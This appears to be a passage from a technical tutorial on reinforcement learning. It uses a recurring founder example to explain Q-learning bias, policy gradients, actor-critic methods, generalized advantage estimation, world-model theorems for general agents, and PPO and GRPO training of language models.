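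Q-learning's target does not depend on what the agent does next, so it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one, or from records of other agents. It converges to the correct values if it stores a separate value for each state-action pair, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

Agents commonly keep trying every action by choosing at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a founder who prefers Steady still gambles one time in twenty, which lowers the value of Early to about 0.49. SARSA, a related method, uses the agent's actual next action in its target, so it learns the values of this exploring policy. Q-learning instead converges to 0.5, the value of Early for a founder who never gambles.

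### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the larger one favours overestimates. The larger estimate is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 only when both are too low, so it averages 0.55.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this does not depend on where the errors come from. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates have errors that add up to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The usual overestimate grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it averages 0.033 for two actions and 0.082 for ten.

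Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states, because the inflated maximum becomes part of their targets. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, so they can change the order of the actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, the order would stay the same and the error would do no harm. Deliberate optimism is a standard way to explore that gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. These overestimates are different because they appear after the agent has updated its values.

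van Hasselt and colleagues looked for the effect in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to play Atari games from the screen. They compared DQN's predictions with the discounted returns that its best policies actually earned. The predictions were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, although the games themselves contained no randomness. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell when the overestimation began.

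Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors. One selects the action and the other evaluates it, so a lucky error in the selection does not carry over into the value. In the example with two equal actions, this gives the correct average of 0.5. When the actions differ, the method underestimates the higher value. With the founder's true values of 0.5 and 0.36 and errors of ±0.1, the ordinary maximum averages 0.515. Double Q-learning selects Gamble a quarter of the time and averages 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.465. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that this underestimation can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy.

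Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN, which selects actions with the current network and evaluates them with the target network, an older copy that DQN already keeps. Its predictions were much closer to the real returns than DQN's, and its scores were much higher in several games. But the two networks are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as a partial remedy for overestimation.

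### Learning the policy directly

Finding the action with the highest Q-value is easy with two actions but hard when an action is a steering angle or the forces in a robot's ten joints. Murphy adds that reducing errors in Q is only indirectly related to earning a higher return. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy in the direction that raises its expected return.

Let the policy depend on a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be its expected return. The gradient ∇ gives the slope with respect to each number in θ. If pθ(τ) is the probability of a history τ with return G(τ), then

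J(θ) = Σ pθ(τ)G(τ), summed over all histories τ

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇pθ(τ)G(τ)

An agent cannot estimate this sum by averaging over its experience, because the terms are not weighted by probabilities. The solution is the identity ∇log p = ∇p/p, which gives ∇p = p∇log p. Substituting it turns the sum into an average over histories:

∇J(θ) = Eπ[G(τ) ∇log pθ(τ)]

The probability of a history is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the outcomes. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Since the environment's part does not depend on θ, its gradient is zero:

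∇log pθ(τ) = Σₜ ∇log πθ(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The agent therefore does not need to know the environment's probabilities. Rewards that came before step t cannot depend on the action at that step, and their terms average to zero, for the same reason as the baselines below. Only the return from step t onwards remains:

∇J(θ) = Eπ[Σₜ γᵗGₜ ∇log πθ(Aₜ | Sₜ)]

The average of Gₜ for a given state and action is the action value, so Qπ(Sₜ, Aₜ) can take the place of Gₜ. That form is the policy gradient theorem. REINFORCE uses the returns themselves. It plays one episode and then updates θ for every step:

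θ ← θ + αγᵗGₜ ∇log πθ(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Each return Gₜ is a single sample of the action value, so REINFORCE needs no learned value function. It raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed.

The founder's policy has one parameter, θ, which sets the probability of Steady to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of log π with respect to θ is then 1 − p for Steady and −p for Gamble. Let θ start at 0, so that both actions are equally likely, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. A company that plays Steady, reaches Traction and succeeds raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. One that gambles and succeeds lowers θ by 0.05. A company that fails has a return of 0 and leaves θ unchanged. Under this policy, Steady leads to success 45% of the time and Gamble 35%, so θ slowly rises.

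In such a small model the gradient can be checked. The expected return from Early is

V(Early) = (0.30 − 0.05p)/(0.88 − 0.38p)

which rises from 0.34 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 1. At the coin toss, its slope with respect to θ is 0.037. The policy gradient theorem gives the same number. Each company passes through Early 1.45 times on average, and each visit contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.449 for Steady and −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.348 for Gamble.

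### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose every company also receives a reward of 10 when it ends, whether it succeeded or failed. Returns are now 10 or 11, so REINFORCE strongly reinforces every action the founder takes, including those that led to failure. The average update still points in the right direction, but each individual update is almost entirely noise.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the action, and to weight the update by Gₜ − b(Sₜ). This leaves the average update unchanged, because in any state s the baseline contributes

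Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity again, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. If the baseline depended on the action, we could not move it outside the sum, and the proof would fail.

The usual baseline is the value function. The weight Gₜ − V(Sₜ) is then positive if the episode went better than expected, and its average for a given action is the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting by the exact advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. If the founder tosses a coin and there is no extra payment of 10, a baseline of 0.40 reduces the variance of an update in Early by about 40%. With the baseline, a failed company also changes the policy, by lowering the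 probability of whatever the founder did.

### Actor-critic learning

With a baseline, REINFORCE still has to wait for the end of the episode. Actor-critic methods learn during it. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the learned value function. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. **Act.** It draws an action Aₜ from the policy and receives Rₜ₊₁ and Sₜ₊₁.
2. **Compute the TD error.** δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), where V of an end state is 0.
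3. **Update the critic.** It adds αδₜ to V(Sₜ), or adjusts a value network in the corresponding direction.
4. **Update the policy.** It adds αγᵗδₜ ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) to θ.

The critic and the policy thus learn from the same number. It shows whether the critic's forecast was too low or too high, and therefore whether the policy's action turned out better or worse than expected.

Suppose the founder tosses a coin for each choice, and the critic has the right values for that policy, about 0.40 for Early and 0.58 for Traction. The founder plays Steady and reaches Traction, so the TD error is +0.18. With α = 0.1, the critic's value for Early rises to 0.418 and θ rises by 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.009. If the company then fails, the next error is −0.58. This lowers the critic's value for Traction, but the founder had no choice there, so the policy does not change. With the same history, REINFORCE with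 the value function as its baseline would lower θ by 0.02 because the return is 0. That would make Steady less likely, even though it led to Traction.

The critic has to adjust as the policy changes, because its values are only right for the policy that produced them. Murphy therefore recommends a larger step size or more updates for the critic than for the policy. Programs that learn from large batches of episodes must also avoid fitting the critic to a batch before using that batch to compute the TD errors. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every TD error is zero and the policy learns nothing.

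### Noise from outcomes and bias from the critic

The TD error is a less noisy signal than the final outcome, as the comparison of Monte Carlo and TD targets showed. For a Steady founder in Early, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, while the TD error with exact values has a variance of 0.03. The rest of the outcome's variance comes from later steps. On average, a Steady company passes through Early twice and Traction once, and the TD error in Traction has a variance of 0.19. With exact values, the errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to that of the outcome: 2 × 0.03 + 0.19 = 0.25. Most of the variance therefore comes from Traction, where the founder has no choice. This noise affects REINFORCE's updates for the founder's decisions, but not updates that use the TD error.

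Using TD errors instead of outcomes helps less when an action's immediate consequences are very uncertain. If this founder gambles once, the outcome has a variance of 0.23 and the TD error has a variance of 0.086. Estimating the advantage of Gamble with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 92 gambles using outcomes, or 35 using TD errors.

These figures assume exact values, and a critic seldom has them. The TD error averages to the advantage only if the critic is right about the next state. (An error in V(Sₜ), the state the agent is leaving, does no harm on average, because that term is only a baseline.) Suppose the critic is right that Traction is worth 0.6 but rates Early at 0.1 instead of 0.5, perhaps after a run of early failures. The average TD errors are then:

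- Steady: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.24
- Gamble: 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.26

The critic undervalues the chance to try again, which is the main benefit of Steady, so the policy moves towards Gamble. Training the policy on more data does not help while the critic stays wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise because noise averages out with enough samples, while bias can make the agent settle on a poor policy.

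### Generalized advantage estimation

Between one TD error and the whole return lies a range of compromises. An agent can add up k rewards before it relies on the critic:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV(Sₜ₊ₖ) − V(Sₜ)

This equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because the values in between cancel. Generalized advantage estimation averages these estimates over all k, with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ that shrink as k grows. The average simplifies to

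Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The agent can compute the advantage estimate Âₜ backwards from the end of an episode, since Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁. The estimate equals the TD error δₜ when λ = 0 and the return minus the baseline when λ = 1. This applies the idea of TD(λ) to advantages. For a Steady founder whose company goes from Early to Traction and then fails, the TD errors are +0.1 and −0.6, so the estimate for the first move is +0.1 with λ = 0, −0.2 with λ = 0.5 and −0.5 with λ = 1.

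The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of different values of λ for a founder who normally plays Steady. The variance is for a critic with exact values. The last column uses the critic that rates Early at 0.1 and shows the average estimate for Steady minus the average estimate for Gamble. The correct difference is +0.14.

| λ | Variance of the estimate for Steady | Steady minus Gamble, with the faulty critic |
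|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.14 |

Here λ = 0.5 is enough to rank the actions correctly, with about a quarter of the variance of the full return. The best λ depends on how wrong the critic is, which the agent does not know.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learned to run and to stand up, and on balancing a pole on a cart. A two-legged robot developed a stable running gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. They found that values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best and that the bias at λ = 0 was prohibitively large. For a two-legged robot learning to stand, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives 0.95 as a common starting point.

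The discount factor γ also reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards. But if the goal is the undiscounted total, a γ below 1 biases the policy even when the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. This may explain why the best λ in these experiments was lower than the best γ.

### When the policy contains the advantages

So far the critic and the policy have contained different information, but under one common change to the objective, the advantages can be calculated exactly from the best policy's probabilities.

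The change is to penalize departures from a reference policy πref. For a single decision with fixed action values Q(a), the agent now maximizes

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/πref(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the reference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the solution as follows. Define the soft value

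V = β log Σₐ πref(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

and the policy

π*(a) = πref(a) exp[(Q(a) − V)/β]

The definition of V ensures that the probabilities of π* add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = V + β log[π*(a)/πref(a)]. Substituting this into the objective cancels πref and leaves

V − β Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π*(a)]

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So π* is the unique best policy, and its logarithm gives the log-ratio identity:

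β log[π*(a)/πref(a)] = Q(a) − V

The right-hand side is the advantage, measured against the soft value. Suppose the founder's action values are fixed at 0.5 for Steady and 0.36 for the other action, the reference policy chooses each action with equal probability, and β = 0.1. The odds of choosing Steady are then exp(0.14/0.1) ≈ 4.06 to 1, a probability of about 0.80, and the soft value is 0.453.

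| Action | Q | Advantage Q − V | Probability under π* | β log(π*/πref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | +0.047 | 0.80 | +0.047 |
| Gamble | 0.36 | −0.093 | 0.20 | −0.093 |

A weaker penalty (a smaller β) brings the policy closer to the greedy choice. At β = 0.01, the founder gambles about once in a million decisions, but at β = 1 the probability of Steady is only 0.53.

The soft value of 0.453 is what the founder can expect once the penalty is subtracted. The two action values average 0.472 and the penalty is 0.020, so the soft advantages average to the penalty, not zero. If the advantage is measured from the ordinary value instead, the log-ratio times β equals the advantage plus the penalty, as Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *VIMPO*.

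The example holds Q fixed, but in the full model the penalty also applies on the founder's later visits to Early. This lowers the action values to about 0.46 and 0.35, and the probability of Steady to about 0.75. The identity still holds if Q and V include the later penalties. Do, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Advantage Matching* (2026) that a policy satisfies the identity everywhere, with its own soft advantages, if and only if it is the best policy. They use this result to train a policy by reducing the squared difference between the identity's two sides. When the agent trains on its own fresh experience, the gradient of this error is the negative of the policy gradient. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) traces a long line of methods built on the same solution, some of which fit log-ratios to rewards or preferences.

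The link extends to the learning rules. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed that a version of Q-learning with the penalty makes the same updates as a policy gradient method that also trains a value function. In their tests on Atari games, a Q-learning program closely reproduced the learning curves of an actor-critic program.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, used the identity to estimate advantages from trained language models. They scored each step of a task by the log-ratio of its probability under the model after reinforcement learning to its probability before. Using these scores to pick the most successful of eight attempts required no further training and worked better than using reward models trained for such judgements. The theory requires an optimal policy, which a real model only approximates. The scores also depend on the choice of reference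 model. If it is too similar to the trained model, the ratio contains little signal, and if it is too different, the ratio mostly reflects differences unrelated to the task.

Oh and colleagues also prove that when outcomes involve chance, the log-ratio still gives the advantage but no longer gives the reward. For example, the founder's Steady move has a log-ratio above zero, although its reward is always 0. Recovering the reward would also require the values of the states before and after the move.

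The policy leaves out those values. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) points out that adding the same constant to every action value in a state does not change the policy. Action values of 0.90 and 0.76 would also make the founder play Steady 80% of the time. The policy shows that Steady is better than Gamble by 0.14, but someone deciding whether to start the company would need the value function.

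## Whether an agent can choose well without estimating outcomes

A founder who always plays Steady makes the best choice every time, and could do so by following the rule "play Steady in Early" without knowing any of the probabilities. But the rule must first be learned or supplied, so there are three separate claims to consider: that an agent needs estimates of outcomes while learning, that it needs them while acting, and that it must store them in an explicit value function.

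### Reflexes and imitation

People who touch a hot stove pull their hand away before they can consider the consequences. The comparison between better and worse responses happened during evolution, as animals with worse reflexes left fewer offspring.

In an equally crude method, a founder could start 100 companies with "always Steady" and 100 with "always Gamble", then adopt the policy that succeeds more often. Since the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.34, the founder would pick Steady about 99% of the time. The founder estimates one success rate for each policy but never estimates the value of Traction. REINFORCE keeps no estimates, but both methods need to observe outcomes.

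A learner who imitates doesn't have to meet even this requirement. In the interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work it out by reasoning. Young hunters copy their elders' methods, which improved over many generations. Sutton accepted this account but considered imitation a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that people share with other animals.

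Sutton mainly objects that pure imitation has no goal, so the learner cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Suppose a founder has copied "always Steady" from an expert, and the market then changes so that Gamble brings Traction 90% of the time. Always gambling now succeeds in 55% of companies, versus 50% for Steady. The imitator has no reason to switch, but a founder who occasionally gambles and counts the results will eventually notice that gambling works better.

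### AlphaGo with parts removed

Researchers can test this more directly in game programs by removing the parts that estimate outcomes and measuring how much worse the program plays. DeepMind did so in its 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap.

AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of the game. A policy network, trained on human games, suggested moves, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. Rollouts gave a second estimate by playing quickly to the end with a simple policy. DeepMind rated different versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%.

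| Parts used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network used a simpler move predictor to guide the search. Removing the value network lowered the program's rating by 474 points, but it still estimated outcomes with its rollouts. So it could play well without storing its estimates in a value function.

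The policy network alone was 1,373 points weaker than the full program. This gap measures the combined benefit of outcome estimates and search, since the network used neither. It still played competently. After further training with policy gradients, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games and used one network for both policy and value. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search, and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without search. The earlier AlphaGo version that beat the European champion had a similar rating, 3,144, but used search. So a trained policy can play at about a professional level without estimating outcomes during the game. But AlphaGo Zero's policy had learned its moves by copying the results of a search that used value estimates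 at every step.

AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo's method to chess and shogi, trained its value output to predict the final result of each game, according to its paper. This is a Monte Carlo target, but Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo waited for final outcomes while "AlphaZero used TD." His remark fits AlphaZero only in a looser sense, because its search averages the values of later positions to judge the current one, and the policy learns from the search. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, did use later value estimates as targets on Atari games, but kept final results for board games.

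### Chess without search

A later chess experiment compared policies and value functions more directly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate positions from 10 million online games. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict one of three things. The table gives the results for small networks with 9 million parameters.

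| Network predicts | How it picks a move | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Highest value among the legal moves | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State values | The move that leaves the opponent in the worst position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Stockfish's best move | Most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Most of the advantage of predicting action values disappeared when Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks the same amount of data. The action-value network had far more in the original comparison, because a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action values but only one state value and one best move. The researchers suggest that imitation does worse partly because the best move alone doesn't show how bad the other moves are.

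The largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicted action values and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, possibly because people resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid defeat.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested the networks of AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, with these tournament ratings:

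| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The value networks did better than the policy networks, but choosing a move with a value network also involves looking one move ahead, because the program evaluates the position after every legal move. This took about 120 milliseconds per move, compared with 4 or 5 for the policy networks. Leela's policy network played about as well as the 270-million-parameter transformer, which scored 2,299 in the same tournament.

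These ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because in the same year Leela's developers reported a transformer that outperformed those of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size and with less computation.

The transformer's values also caused a weakness in its play. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so the network rated a checkmate in three moves no higher than one in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The corridor with γ = 1 has the same problem, because the long and short routes have equal values. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

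All of these programs learned using outcome estimates. Stockfish produced the training data by searching ahead, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. The networks then reproduced much of the result in a single pass.

A policy network may also estimate outcomes internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network in positions with one clearly best line of play. From the network's internal activity, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This result makes good play without explicit search weaker evidence that an agent can choose well without estimating outcomes. A reflex or a two-line rule is clearer evidence because it is too simple to contain a forecast.

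### When the policy is simpler than the value function

A policy may be simpler to represent than a value function. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a family of problems based on Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a set of connected gates that compute AND, OR and NOT on zeros and ones.

Suppose the gates are numbered so that each depends only on earlier ones. The agent sees the circuit's wiring, but every gate's value starts out unknown. At each step the agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's value if its inputs are known. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the last gate's value is 1, and 0 otherwise.

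The best policy is to pick the first gate whose output is still unknown. The agent can follow this policy without working out any outputs itself, because the environment computes them. But the value of the starting position is 1 if the last gate will output 1 and 0 otherwise, so to know that value in advance, the agent would have to work through the whole circuit itself.

Feng and Zhong show that a network with a fixed number of layers can represent this problem's transitions, rewards and best policy, but not its best action values, even if the width of the layers grows polynomially with the size of the circuit. The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision and that TC⁰ ≠ P. TC⁰ contains the problems that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve, and P those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes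 differ, but nobody has proved it. A network whose depth grows with the circuit could still compute the action values.

In other problems, the policy is just as hard as the value function. Feng and Zhong's other main example gives the agent a logical formula. The agent can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula comes out true. To choose well between these options, it must know whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. The environment's rules are again easy to represent.

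The difference comes from the option to give up. If the agent in the circuit problem can give up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, it must know before its first move what the last gate will be, and the simple policy no longer works. The founder faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to start the company.

If there are few actions, the best policy is never much harder to represent than the best action values, because comparing the action values gives the policy. Feng and Zhong also measured how hard each is to approximate on four simulated robots. They trained an agent for each robot, then fitted networks of various sizes to the agent's policy, its action values, and the environment's transitions and rewards. The relative error was always largest for the action values, smaller for the policy and smallest for the transitions and rewards. But the agent's policy was itself a network,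 which may have made it easy for another network to copy.

A policy can be easy to represent but hard to find, so these results about what an agent has to store don't settle whether it must estimate outcomes to learn the policy.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Each of these policies serves a single goal, but an agent that can pursue many goals needs to know more about its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Their result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

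The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in.
- The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach Traction, then Success", or several such sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must only satisfy the regret bound

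Pr(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(the best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best agent could.

The founder example fits these assumptions if a new company starts in Early whenever the last one ends. Suppose we want to find out how often Gamble leads to Traction without looking at the table. We offer the agent two bets on its next ten gambles in Early. It can start with Gamble to bet that at most k of them will lead to Traction, or start with Steady to bet that more than k will. The opening move only signals the agent's choice and does not count towards the ten.

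The true probability is 0.6, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k | More than k | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Steady |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | Steady |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Gamble |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Gamble |

The agent switches from Steady to Gamble when k reaches 6. Dividing 6 by the ten gambles gives an estimate of 0.6. An agent with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because at k = 5 and k = 6 the worse bet is less than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.5, the agent could switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate could be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

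Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the complete table of transitions. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/[(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

A bet on 100 gambles has a depth of 201, because each gamble adds two subgoals and the opening move adds one. With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.055. Even with δ = 0.9, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. So even an agent that often does much worse than the best one must have accurate information about its environment, provided it is never hopeless at very long tasks.

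Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for 100 gambles is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible and still satisfy the regret bound.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. For one medium goal depth, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 with more training. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

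The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model, which the extraction method could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model, but not that an agent trained without one would develop one. The argument for that second claim relies on the theorem.

### Agents the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to agents with one narrow goal. The policy "Always Steady" shows at most that Steady is no worse than Gamble, and many different probability tables would lead to the same choice.

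Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no model. An agent that wants to reach Traction on the next step picks Gamble whether the two actions' chances of success are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.06 and 0.05, so its choices show which action is more likely to work but not how likely either is to work.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model of the world. Engineers need not build in a separate model, since ordinary training could produce one implicitly. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct the probabilities, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They hope that overseers could use such reconstructions to check whether an agent's plans are safe, although this would require methods that work in environments with far more than 20 states.

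### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see the true state.

Random agents need a stricter regret bound. An agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a coin wins half the time, because exactly one of the bets will come true. It therefore does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the environment, so Cifuentes requires δ to be below 1/2. The estimate now comes from the value of k at which the agent's more likely opening move changes. This guarantee is weaker. With 100 gambles, P = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error rises from 0.055 to about 0.085.

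The result for hidden states is more surprising, since it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually try the action in the right state often enough, whether or not it notices. Its only real decision is which bet to choose at the start, which requires knowing the probability.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on two unusual features of the setup. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any probabilities. With a time penalty, the theorem might not hold. We can therefore infer little from the extension about a real founder, who has limited time and judges success by what can be observed.

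Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original bets combine a huge number of sequences, such as every way of reaching Traction at most 50 times in 100. The new ones combine only two, such as "reach Traction on eight gambles in a row" or "fail on five in a row". In the founder example, the chance of eight successes is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017 and the chance of five failures is 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010, so the agent should bet on the successes. If the bet requires nine successes, the five failures become very slightly more likely. These two choices alone place the probability of reaching Traction between about 0.58 and 0.60. With these goals, the error for agents that do not choose at random shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

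### From a model to a value

An agent that has a model of transitions must still combine it with the reward and solve the Bellman equation to get a value function. In the circuit problem, the agent can know every rule and still need a long calculation to find the value.

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a policy can be learned without explicitly modelling the world, although good decisions often require the policy to capture some of the world's workings implicitly. A single network can also serve as both policy and model if it learns to predict both actions and observations. It acts as a policy when it predicts the next action, and as a model when it predicts what an action will lead to.

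Values can also be implicit in a policy. Suppose the founder can either start the company or take a lottery ticket with the same prize as success and a known chance of winning. A founder who chooses well takes the ticket if that chance is above 0.5 and starts the company if it is below. The chance at which the founder switches is the value of Early. The policy of an agent that chooses well for every possible ticket must therefore encode this value, even if no part of the agent was built to store values.

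## Training language models with and without a critic

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, the reward is usually 0 for every token except the last, where a checking program gives 1 if the final answer is correct. Each answer is one episode, and γ is usually 1. The value of a partial answer is therefore the chance that the model will go on to get the problem right.

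Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out that nothing in this environment is left to chance. Writing a token simply adds it to the text. The action value of a token is then the value of the longer text, and for every token before the last,

Advπ(sₜ, aₜ) = Vπ(sₜ₊₁) − Vπ(sₜ)

In the founder example, a single TD error reflects both the quality of the move and luck. When a language model only generates text, a TD error computed from exact values would equal the advantage. This no longer holds if the model runs commands or searches the web, because the results are uncertain. The difficulty is that nobody has exact values, and an answer may contain tens of thousands of tokens with one score at the end.

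### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is an actor-critic method. Most early work on training language models from human feedback used it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and each answer receives a score.
2. The critic predicts a value at every token. It is usually a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of the next token.
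3. Generalized advantage estimation turns these predictions and the score into an advantage Âₜ for each token.
4. The policy takes one or more gradient steps, and the critic moves its predictions towards the observed returns.

After a few gradient steps, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, so the advantages become less reliable. PPO therefore removes the incentive for large changes. Let ρₜ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

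min[ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ]

where clip limits ρₜ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.60 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.40 brings none. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the policy can still correct itself.

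### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, it differs from PPO in how it constructs the advantage. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

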